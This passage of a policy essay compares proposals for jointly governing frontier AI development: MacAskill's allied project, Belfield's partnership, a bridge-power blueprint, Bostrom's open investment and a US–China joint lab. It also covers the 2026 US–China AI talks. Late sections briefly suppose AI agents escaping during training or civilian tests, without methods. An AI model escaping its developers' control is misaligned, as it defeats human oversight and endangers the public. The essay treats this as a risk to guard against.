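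A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, at least six of the nine. The other owners would hold at most 48%, so they could not pass anything over American opposition.

The two-thirds vote is a weaker check on the United States than it seems, because companies may own shares without voting. If members count votes as a share of all equity, the United States has 52% and needs another 14.7 percentage points, which is almost everything the other founders hold. But if companies bought the whole 23% and members counted only countries' shares, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds, and would need nobody else's vote.

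The rule that six founders must agree is therefore the more reliable protection, but the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits it and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The omission may be an oversight, since MacAskill includes the rule in his main proposal, but it would matter a great deal in a real treaty.

The draft's list of major decisions includes which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model or release its weights, whether a country is in good standing, and how to enforce or amend the treaty. Members would also set limits on the goals and behaviour that developers train into the AI, for instance to prevent it from being loyal to one country or person.

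Starting a training run is one of the most hazardous stages, but it is not on the list. Members would have some control over it through a responsible scaling policy, which would set safety conditions for building more capable models and would need a two-thirds vote to pass. Once they approved the policy, the United States could presumably start any run that met those conditions.

### What companies could still do

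The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AI instead of using its own staff. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise carry out. The project would own the resulting models, though members could vote to transfer the commercial rights to a company. Companies could invest in the project and receive a share of the profits.

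This arrangement is much easier to imagine than nationalising the companies, and it gives them a reason to cooperate. But it leaves the project dependent on its contractors for information, so the member states would need their own people inside the laboratory.

The ban on outside work is fairly narrow. Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP outside it, and inspectors would have to be able to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The project could change this threshold as training methods improved. The initial threshold is a thousand times the highest limit in MIRI's draft agreement, so companies could still do a great deal of advanced work.

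MacAskill wants a monopoly mainly on AI that can build better AI. Other advanced systems, such as those that help people forecast events or reason about ethics, might make the transition safer. According to Forethought's summary of a companion note, it is uncertain whether developers can separate these abilities. If they can't, a model trained for permitted work might also be good at AI research, and inspectors would have to judge each large training run individually, which a monopoly is supposed to make unnecessary.

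### Keeping the weights from any one country

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. To guard against an American takeover, the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights so that unlocking them required the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

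One method that MacAskill mentions is Shamir's secret sharing, which divides a secret among several people. The idea is easiest to see with a straight line. Two points are enough to fix a line, but a person who knows only one point has no idea where the line goes. With nine founders and a threshold of six, the project would use a longer equation:

y = *k* + *a*x + *b*x² + *c*x³ + *d*x⁴ + *e*x⁵

The number *k* is the key to the weights, and a computer chooses the other five numbers at random. Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six founders can combine their points to calculate *k*, while five founders together learn nothing about it. (Real systems use a special form of arithmetic to guarantee this.)

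The method protects stored weights better than weights in use. Chips normally need the weights in readable form to train or run a model, and the host state might find a way to copy them then. The method also treats all founders alike, so six allies could unlock the model without American consent. The United States might object to that more strongly than to any voting rule.

MacAskill thinks the United States might also reject the shutdown switches. As an alternative, he suggests that each founder could own some of the chips and destroy its own if others break the agreement. An ally could then reduce the computing power available to a government that had seized the project, but the remaining chips would keep running.

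### What outsiders would receive

The plan depends on countries outside the project agreeing to do no unauthorised training above the threshold. Countries that complied and did not attack the members could buy restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. The members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade with the members.

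The promised share of profits is small for a large country. If every country were in good standing, China, with about 17% of the world's people, would receive about 0.86% of the profits from the part divided by population and another 0.03% from the part divided equally. This is less than 1%, compared with 52% for the United States. It might be an enormous sum if AGI transformed the economy, but a government worried about its relative power would care more about the gap.

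A promise about sovereignty would also be hard to enforce against the only organisation that had AGI. Forethought's proposed treaty doesn't give outsiders a switch or part of the key, so they would have to rely on the founders to restrain one another.

### Temporary terms and MacAskill's doubts

Like Intelsat's first agreements, the treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had reached AGI.

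Renegotiation helped America's partners in 1973 because their bargaining position had improved. Five years after AGI, their position might be much worse. The United States would have half of the project's computing power and a veto over any amendment, and it might no longer need foreign chips or researchers. Forethought noted in 2025 that the United States may be less willing to commit to giving up later influence if it expects its dominance to grow. An allied government would be safer asking for strong rights at the start.

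The United States would also have to prefer the project to going it alone. MacAskill expects it to want foreign researchers, a secure supply of chips and help with the cost. He adds that allies could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, supply China, or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. He admits that many such threats look unlikely now, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. Intelsat offers little guidance on such threats, because the United States shared its satellites without being threatened.

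MacAskill tentatively considers an international project feasible and the best of the feasible options. He worries mainly that the arrangement would be very unusual, that bureaucracy would lead to bad decisions, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. In a footnote to his Forethought note, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that software improvements alone would produce only a muted intelligence explosion, and that companies would solve the problem of making AI do what people intend because of ordinary commercial incentives. Both changes weaken the case for taking frontier development away from companies.

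### Whether an allied project would end the race

MacAskill's plan would remove much of the rivalry inside the coalition. American companies that now race to build the most capable model would instead compete for a contract, and the winner could pause to address a safety problem without losing customers to the others. This matters because most frontier companies are American.

The plan would not remove the rivalry with China, and could make it worse. The project would spend more on each training run than any company would, and its members might agree to withhold the best chips from countries that refused to cooperate. MacAskill concedes that the larger runs would bring AGI sooner, which he would "gladly" accept in exchange for giving the developers more control over when to stop and start.

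How much control they would gain depends on the size of their lead. Training compute has recently grown sixteenfold every two years, and efficiency tenfold. At those rates, a competitor's effective compute would grow 160-fold in two years. A competitor that was level with the American companies before the project began would match a training run ten times larger after about 11 months, and one three times larger after about five months.

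The project's lead would allow a few short pauses, but a long one would use it up. Export controls could give the project more time, but they would also give China more reason to steal the weights of a model it could not build itself.

MacAskill replies that outsiders would be better off than under an American national project, and so would have less reason to steal, race or threaten war. China could also join, but the United States would have a permanent majority and a veto over any change to the rules. The Soviet Union feared much the same when it considered the Baruch Plan. MacAskill lists a race or conflict with an excluded China as a disadvantage of his plan compared with a project led by the United Nations, which he considers less feasible.

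### Belfield's partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a more gradual route to an American-led project. He would combine the project with national regulation, an international inspection agency and controls on advanced chips. The project's members would be the United States, its democratic allies and leading Western companies. Unlike MacAskill, he includes Taiwan.

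The partnership would grow in five phases:

1. Governments agree on a pilot project, commit money and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. The partnership builds a large cluster and trains a frontier model on it, with strict security and safety tests before, during and after the run.
3. If the pilot succeeds, members pay for a larger cluster and a new model, probably every one or two years.
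4. The remaining private and national frontier projects join the partnership.
5. The partnership makes agreements with adversaries, above all China, on monitoring and verification.

In the fourth phase, governments would not have to ban private training runs. Chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership. After using the chips for a frontier run, the partnership would sell or transfer them to licensed companies and public agencies. A company that refused to join could still develop smaller models.

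Unlike signing one large treaty, the gradual approach lets governments find out whether they work well together before they give up much, and stop paying if they don't. But until the fourth phase, the pilot would be one more frontier developer competing with existing companies for chips and staff. If governments lost interest after the pilot, they would have added to the AI race.

Belfield compares his partnership with a private project and an American government project on seven qualities. In his judgement, the partnership ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, reducing adversarial competition and resisting misuse, second to the American government project for security, and last for feasibility. He does not rank a project that includes China. He considers such a project neither feasible nor desirable because of espionage and the military value of AI.

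Sharing the cost would help persuade governments to join. A 2024 estimate put the cost of a frontier training run at $10–100 million, rising to $10–100 billion within a decade if trends continued. A run of 10^29 FLOP, which may be possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. The necessary investment would be hundreds of billions of dollars. Allies could contribute money, energy, researchers and the factories that make the chips.

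He prefers the comparison with the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads, one company is the main contractor, and allies' access depends on what they contribute. He concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

He also expects stronger American leadership than MacAskill does. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. The American government would probably consult allies without giving them a formal vote, although they could withdraw if they disliked its decisions. The threat of withdrawal is strong while the project needs more Dutch machines or Taiwanese chips. It would do little to restrain a government that already had enough chips and a finished model, so the plan offers less protection against dictatorship than MacAskill's.

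Security would be difficult even among allies. Belfield notes that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the wartime bomb project, was a British citizen. Belfield wants strict vetting and secure, windowless workplaces, but expects these to slow research and drive some staff away.

Belfield recognises that the partnership might threaten China, but gives several reasons why an American national project might seem more threatening. A president would find it hard to plan a secret attack that depended on the cooperation of allies and companies. The members would also have to tell one another when a training run was due and how much compute it would use, and they could pass some of this information on to China. Finally, a partnership that raised its spending in public stages would have less room to hide an equally large secret project.

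These are good reasons to prefer an allied project to a secret national one, but they do less to answer a rival's main fear that the project will succeed. Knowing the date of a training run would not protect China from the resulting model. Belfield also leaves agreements with adversaries until last, when the partnership might be far ahead. Emery‑Xu and colleagues expect limits to be easiest to negotiate before that point. By the fifth phase, China might have little to offer in return for restraint except a promise not to attack or sabotage the project.

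### A project without the United States or China

Countries that fear dependence on either great power could build frontier models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) sets out this option for "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and resources that cannot stay at the frontier alone. Its 29 authors include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and several people at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

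Abecassis and colleagues argue that these countries otherwise face two bad choices. If they rely on American or Chinese AI, a foreign government may restrict their access, raise the price or obtain their data. If they avoid it, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. Models with public weights would help for now, but governments may stop companies from publishing weights once models become dangerous enough.

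An estimate from November 2025 put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. A count from the same source for October 2025 gave the United States the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips and China 231,000. The other G7 countries had 79,000 combined, so the American total was almost 14 times theirs.

The authors also projected what the leading developers would spend:

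| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These figures start from one training run and one cluster in 2025 and assume that past growth rates continue. They leave out researchers' pay, and a laboratory needs many experiments and several large runs to stay at the frontier. The paper warns that its method has serious limitations, and cites a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that training runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2026, several times its own estimate.

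Even so, a group of rich countries could afford these sums. The European Union had committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, roughly the projected price of one leading cluster in 2028. Its plans included five "Gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together these would have about half the estimated number of chips in the United States in 2025, and splitting a single large training run across five sites would be less efficient than doing it at one.

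Abecassis and colleagues would focus on better training methods and on making AI reliable enough for hospitals, banks and governments, because they do not expect to match American spending. They also hope to bring researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent because it includes people who have settled in the United States.

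The project would also depend on the United States, one of the powers it is meant to be independent of. According to the paper's own notes, access to enough computing power means, in practice, American-produced chips. The US government could delay or block their sale if it disliked the project.

The blueprint is the clearest case of a proposal that would add a competitor. It would not require the United States or China to give anything up, and it would not ban national programmes even among its members. A project that reached the frontier would be another developer to monitor, with weights that could be stolen, while one that fell well short would have little effect on the race between the United States and China.

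Abecassis and colleagues reply that a project with public aims would not have to seek short-term profit and could compete for researchers by being more responsible, which might lead companies to improve their own safety practices. They also think that countries with their own frontier model would have more influence over international rules. The argument about influence seems stronger, because developers do not have to adopt a newcomer's safety standards, but governments usually pay more attention to countries that have something they want.

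A middle-power project could be a useful step towards a broader agreement. MacAskill and Belfield both suggest that allies could threaten to build one if the United States excluded them. Belfield doubts that the threat would be fully credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection. For the same reason, such a project would be more likely to merge with an American one than to lead to a balanced agreement among the United States, China and everyone else.

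### Bostrom's open global investment

Governments could share the benefits of AI without running a project themselves. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that companies continue to build AI while people and governments around the world buy shares in them. He presents the idea as an option for comparison rather than a firm conviction.

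In one version, a single American company would lead. The United States and cooperating governments could subsidize it and restrict its competitors' access to chips. Foreign governments, including China's, could buy shares up to some limit, such as 20% per country. Some shares might carry many more votes than others, so the company could sell rights to a large part of its profits without giving up control. In another version, several companies would compete, much as they do now. Bostrom does not choose between the two.

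The host government would still regulate the companies and could stop them from developing or releasing unsafe models. It would promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares. Placing some data centres abroad would make it harder for the government to break these promises.

Bostrom has several reasons for thinking his model more practical than a new international organisation:

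- Property and company law already exist, and courts and investors know how they work. A new body would face an intelligence explosion with untested rules.
- Current owners, researchers and governments would lose less than under nationalisation or a treaty monopoly, so they would have less reason to resist.
- Investors in many countries would have a personal interest in protecting the company from seizure.
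- Governments could start at once, while a treaty might take years and an organisation with staff from many countries would be hard to keep secure.

The second and fourth reasons are persuasive. The industry is already moving in this direction, since both OpenAI and Anthropic filed to go public in 2026. The first is less certain. Company law works well in normal times, but Bostrom himself expects governments to be tempted to seize a company that becomes vital to national security, especially if it also makes huge profits and puts people out of work.

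He also argues that his model would be fairer than an American government project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If the United States, with 4.2% of the world's people, divided a national project equally and only among its citizens, the figure would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and the comparison does not cover an allied project like MacAskill's, which would reserve part of its profits for other countries.

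States can hold shares and still keep their own programmes, so wide shareholding is not joint operation. Wide shareholding would also do little about competition between companies. Bostrom accepts that if several companies remain, one that refuses to build a harmful product may lose the business to another. A single company would avoid this problem at home but concentrate power much as a government monopoly would.

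Bostrom does not expect owning shares in an American AI company to lead China to abandon its own programme at present. He thinks it might make the race slightly less urgent, and might lead a rival to step back if everyone came to believe that racing was extremely dangerous. Even then, a Chinese shareholder would receive dividends and perhaps a vote at the annual meeting, but not the right to examine a training run. A government deciding whether it could safely stop its own programme would still need inspectors or a place inside the laboratory to find out what the company was training.

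## A joint laboratory of the United States and China

An allied project would leave China outside the most advanced work, with strong reason to continue its own. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, propose instead that the American and Chinese governments jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world. Both countries would get its models at the same time, so neither would have to fear that the other would reach advanced AI first.

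### Why they would share models instead of limiting them

Goldstein and Salib think the race is dangerous even for the country that expects to win. The winner might gain complete military dominance, and the loser might not survive a war. A country that sees itself falling behind also has a reason to attack while it still can. Both countries would therefore be safer if they obtained very powerful AI together and kept the current balance of power.

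They reject disarmament because a country that gave up frontier AI would also give up the medicines, inventions and wealth that it expects from the same models. By contrast, when the United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons, they could spend the savings on housing or schools.

This contrast with nuclear weapons is overstated. Atomic energy also promised civilian benefits in 1946, which is why the American consultants wanted an international body to run reactors. Countries could also limit AI without giving it up. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, would leave existing models in use, so countries would lose only the additional benefits of more capable models. That loss could still be very large, especially if the halt lasted for decades.

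The argument for sharing is that a model, unlike a missile, costs almost nothing to copy. If the United States gave China a copy of its best model, China would catch up at once. Being ahead would bring no decisive advantage if the leader always shared.

Half of this exchange already takes place, since Chinese developers publish almost all their models for anyone to download, according to Brookings. American companies mostly keep their best models private, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in software. White House officials have also accused Chinese companies of improper distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Goldstein and Salib would make this kind of copying official policy, while Washington treats it as theft.

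A government's promise to share its best AI model would be hard to believe, because it could keep that model secret and hand over an inferior one. The other government could test what it received, but it could not tell from the tests whether a better model existed. Goldstein and Salib propose the joint laboratory to solve this problem.

### How the laboratory would work

The laboratory would merge a leading company from each country. Goldstein and Salib suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek, and call the result "OpenSeek". It would offer researchers the highest pay and the most compute, and both governments would direct their AI investments to it. Part of its purpose would be to let researchers from the two countries pick up one another's ideas, which competing companies try to prevent.

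The laboratory would train one base model, then fine-tune it or train it further to make an American version and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. The two countries would also divide the compute used to run the models about equally. Otherwise, a country with 10,000 times as much compute as its rival could run 10,000 times as many copies.

An equal division of compute would require a large transfer from the United States to China. By the November 2025 estimate, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute and China had 15%. If the two countries pooled their compute and split it evenly, each would have 45%, which would cut the American share by two-fifths and triple China's. The United States could instead let China build up to the American level, but China would then need five times as much compute as it had.

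American policy is moving in the opposite direction. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. A few days later Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

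The merger would also be difficult to undo. If the laboratory broke up after a year, its Chinese researchers would go home knowing how OpenAI trains its models.

### Whether either country could secretly do better

Goldstein and Salib accept that both countries are secure only "so long as the joint lab remains at the bleeding edge". They propose no way to check that neither country is building a better model at home, so the original problem remains. A government that might have shared an inferior model could instead send some good researchers to the laboratory and keep better ones in a secret programme.

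The laboratory would at least make this harder. A secret programme would have to compete with the combined staff and budgets of both countries while hiding its chips. If it had a tenth of the laboratory's compute, it would be about 11 months behind at recent rates of growth in compute and efficiency.

This estimate assumes that the secret programme would start from nothing, but the programme could start with the joint laboratory's latest model. It would also benefit from everything the laboratory discovered while keeping its own discoveries secret. A training method that was ten times more efficient would make up for having a tenth of the compute.

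Each government's head start would depend on what it received. If it received the weights of its national version, it could secretly continue training them. If the laboratory kept the weights and answered requests over a network, the host state could cut off the other country, and staff might see requests from both countries' armed forces. Goldstein and Salib do not say which arrangement they prefer, although the equal division of compute suggests that each country would run its own copies. The chips that run those copies can also train models, so each country would have much of the equipment needed for a secret programme.

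Private companies are a further difficulty, because the proposal merges only two laboratories and refers to the "global competitors" of the new one. If Anthropic, Google and the other Chinese developers continued their frontier work, the joint laboratory would be an additional programme alongside the national ones and would have to outspend them all every year. Banning that work would require both governments to enforce the ban and check that the other was doing so.

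The design therefore needs the same chip registers and searches for hidden data centres as an agreement based on inspection. States that could find secret programmes could simply agree on a limit instead, but a joint laboratory would make a missed violation less serious. Under a halt, a hidden programme could eventually overtake everyone because nobody else would be advancing. A laboratory that kept advancing would probably stay ahead of a small hidden programme, so the design could tolerate somewhat worse inspection.

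### What it would do to the pace of development

Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to be more careful than two countries in a race. If both governments owned the leading developer, it could stop a training run after an accident without giving either an advantage.

However, everything that would keep the laboratory ahead would also speed up AI development. The laboratory would combine the best researchers from both countries and, with government money, quickly acquire the world's largest stock of compute. Its models would probably improve faster than those of either company on its own. If private competitors remained, they would catch up during any long pause.

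Even without private competitors, the length of a safe pause would depend on how small a secret programme inspectors could detect. If they could detect any programme with more than a tenth of the laboratory's compute, a programme just below that size could catch up with a paused laboratory only by using its chips more efficiently. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold improvement in efficiency every two years, and at that rate catching up would take about two years. If inspectors could detect a programme with a hundredth of the compute, catching up would take about four years.

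These times are too generous if the secret programme starts with a copy of the laboratory's model, which it then has to improve on rather than reproduce. But in general, the less the two governments can see of each other's programmes, the faster their joint laboratory has to move to reassure them. Without good inspection, the laboratory might end the race between the two countries but develop AI just as quickly.

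### Whether equal access would calm the two sides

Equal access would reduce one of the main causes of a preventive attack, the fear of falling permanently behind. A government that is about to receive the same model as its rival has much less reason to bomb the rival's data centres.

But sharing the same model would not give the two countries equal power. A country that could build more drones, or whose electric grid was better protected against cyberattacks, would get more military value from it. Each government would also secretly adapt its version for military use, so neither would know how dangerous the other's had become.

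The effect on security would depend largely on whether the models were more useful for attack or defence. If they found flaws in software faster than engineers could repair them, each country might be tempted to strike before the other did, as the consultants of 1946 feared with atomic bombs. If the models were better at repairing flaws, they would make both countries safer. The balance between the two countries might therefore change even if both received every model on the same day.

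The two versions would also share their weaknesses. An error in the base model could affect both countries' hospitals and armies at once, and each side's engineers would know enough about the other's model to look for ways to trick it. Being equally vulnerable might discourage an attack, but it might also lead each government to decide that it needed a separate model for its most important systems, which would restart the competition the laboratory was supposed to end.

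The American government does not see equality as safer. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Many Americans would also object to helping the Chinese government build a model suited to its own values. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which favours talks with China, calls the country the top exporter of surveillance equipment. The joint laboratory could refuse to train a model for surveillance, but a government with the weights could do that training itself.

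### The talks of 2026

The two governments are a long way from sharing a laboratory. Their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, made little progress. Brookings blames mismatched delegations, since the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the two countries then had no formal discussions of AI risks until 2026.

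Trump and Xi agreed to a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May. The first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. Choosing senior economic officials gave the dialogue political weight but also placed AI safety in the same negotiations as tariffs, where either side might try to trade one for the other.

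During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another session in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). China called the talks an AI dialogue, while the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)).

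By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). A government can also report only what its companies have noticed and told it. In July, Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm, so China could have first learned of the attack from the news.

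American officials played down expectations before the next summit. On 10 November Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said there had been technical-level talks but he had nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). The same day Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

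Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said their countries should coordinate more closely on security risks from AI and keep AI under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two countries would "do some joint guardrails". He gave no details or timetable. At the Shenzhen summit, he had opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

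Bessent described a more specific understanding that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement. No written statement after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It also would not limit the training of new models or stop an agent from escaping during a civilian test.

The November session was due on the 27th, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed the date. In the first days of December there was still no public account of the meeting, so it is unclear whether it took place. On 1 December the Chinese commerce ministry again complained about American restrictions on chips and rented computing power, which it considers an attempt to suppress Chinese AI (World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政*). Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the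 year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

### Keeping a lead and refusing a slowdown

The American government wants to manage some risks jointly while staying ahead of China. Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins". In September Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

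Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow down, but with democracies keeping as large a lead over autocracies as possible. He argues that the lead would give them "breathing room" to pace development, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. He would make a slowdown safe by keeping China well behind, whereas Goldstein and Salib take almost the opposite approach and would remove the need to race by letting China catch up.

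A lead would let American companies pause without losing their position, but the plan gives China no reason to slow down, since it works best if China stays behind. China's foreign ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. The Chinese government has also rejected a slowdown, which it sees as an American attempt to assert technological dominance, according to Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute.

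The export controls help explain Beijing's objection. A slowdown that froze both countries at their present levels would preserve the American lead, and the United States would still be restricting the chips China needs to catch up. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, said Washington seems to want joint management of the risks while it keeps its advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

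Chinese officials and scholars are more open to discussing particular dangers. In May an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's most respected foreign policy institutes, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective governance. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and preferred narrow agreements on shared risks. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on testing and incidents, but said China would not accept a passive role in a system the United States had designed.

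Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster set two conditions in a post. The two countries should first distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and the United States should show that any rules applied equally to its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met the second condition, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that requires outside audits of frontier models. This is rather generous, since the audits begin only in 2028 and the federal government has not published its own system for reviewing models.

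Many American analysts want the talks to stay modest. Brookings recommends regular meetings between technical experts, with no binding commitments and no discussion of export controls. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the dangers of its own models out of self-interest, whatever the other did. He argues that without information about each other's safety work, American and Chinese leaders will each assume that the other country is doing none.

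Sheehan does not expect either side to take the other's word. He thinks officials can often tell during a long discussion whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. That is useful, but a government that understands a danger can still run a secret programme. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

The Center for American Progress wanted the US and Chinese governments to go further and discuss how to slow development. It proposed that they agree on which threats would justify slowing down and form a working group that included scientists and AI companies. Such talks would at least show whether China's refusal is firm or depends on the terms, and they would require Washington to say what the United States would slow down.

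### Smaller steps

Goldstein and Salib's point about free copying applies better to safety methods than to models. If an American laboratory finds a reliable way to keep agents from escaping, it loses little by giving the method to China and gains some protection from Chinese accidents. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on control and on alignment (making AI do what people intend). It thinks it could be worthwhile for the United States to publish even if China did not reciprocate.

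Sharing safety research is difficult because some of it also helps people build more capable models. Sheehan suggests comparing the two effects, and would probably share a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Tests for dangerous abilities need particular care, because a detailed test of whether a model can design a new pathogen may help someone train it to do so.

Joint testing would go further. The Center for American Progress cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities, and wants a working group to find out what this means. In the simplest version, each country would run the same tests on its own models, and the two would compare results. This would reveal few secrets, but neither side could be sure that the other had tested its best model or reported the results honestly.

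A stronger version would let testers from both countries examine the same models. American testers can already download most Chinese models, but Chinese testers have no similar access to the leading American ones, so equal access would require a larger concession from the United States. A shared site could let testers query a model without seeing its weights, but they still would not know whether a better model existed elsewhere.

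Other proposals would need even less trust. Xiao Qian suggests exercises in which officials practise responding to an AI accident, together or in parallel. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, suggests sharing good practices in cybersecurity and coordinating against misuse by terrorists. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the United States could influence China by openly showing what it has observed and how it is responding. The Center for American Progress suggested opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack.

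In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Both have some experience with this; China, for example, already requires developers to register and test many models. But duties that begin at release would again fail to cover a model that escapes during training. To learn about that danger, experts from the two governments will have to discuss what happens inside the laboratories, where each country also keeps the secrets that a joint laboratory would require it to share.

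## What would keep joint operation stable

A joint AI project would last only as long as each member preferred staying to leaving with whatever it could take. Members could take a great deal. A host state would have the building and the chips, every member's researchers would know the methods, and anyone who copied the weights would have the model.

| Arrangement | What states pool | Who belongs | What members may still do alone | Who could seize the facility | What happens on collapse |
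|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 plan | Uranium mines, enrichment, plutonium production, weapons research | Ideally every state | Use tracers; run licensed research and power reactors | Any state with a plant on its soil | Each host keeps its plants |
| Urenco | Commercial enrichment and centrifuge research | Britain, Germany, the Netherlands | Enrich for weapons (Britain only); do research the company declines | Each host state | Hosts keep working plants but lack some manufacturing skills |
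| Eurodif | The cost and output of one plant | France and its partners, including Iran | Run their own nuclear programmes | France | France keeps the plant; partners claim money |
| Inspection, as Scher and colleagues propose | Monitoring only | The United States and China, then others | Use existing models; do small training runs | Nobody needs to, since each state keeps its own chips | Each state resumes its own programme |
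| MAGIC | All training above a compute limit | Any state | Build narrow systems and smaller models | The neutral host, or a power that invades it | Whoever holds the site has the only frontier laboratory |
| Allied project | Development of AGI | The United States and eight allies, then others | Train models up to a high limit, or beyond it with permission | The United States, or another host for its share | The United States keeps half the chips and probably the contractors |
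| US-China laboratory | Leading researchers and one base model | The United States and China | Adapt the model; perhaps keep other frontier companies | Whichever country hosts it | Both know the methods and may have the model |

Urenco and Eurodif could survive quarrels partly because neither had a monopoly. A partner that fell out with the others could try to buy fuel elsewhere, and no host badly wanted what seizing a plant would have given it. If a joint project had a monopoly on frontier AI, a member that lost access would have no other supplier, and one that took the model would have something nobody else could match.

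A joint AI project would also be harder to dissolve cleanly than a joint enrichment plant. When Iran and France fell out over Eurodif, the plant stayed in France and the two governments argued about money. If a joint AI laboratory broke up, every member that had handled the weights might keep a copy. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a state may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy of a model, even if it has, so members that agreed to destroy their model could still suspect one another of keeping it.

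### When a member would rather stay

A simple model helps to show what would hold the members together. Suppose membership is worth *B* to a state. If the state defects, there is a chance *p* that the others stop it in time, in which case it loses *P*. Otherwise it gains *G*. On average, defection is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pP*, so the state does better to stay when:

*B* > (1 − *p*)*G* − *pP*

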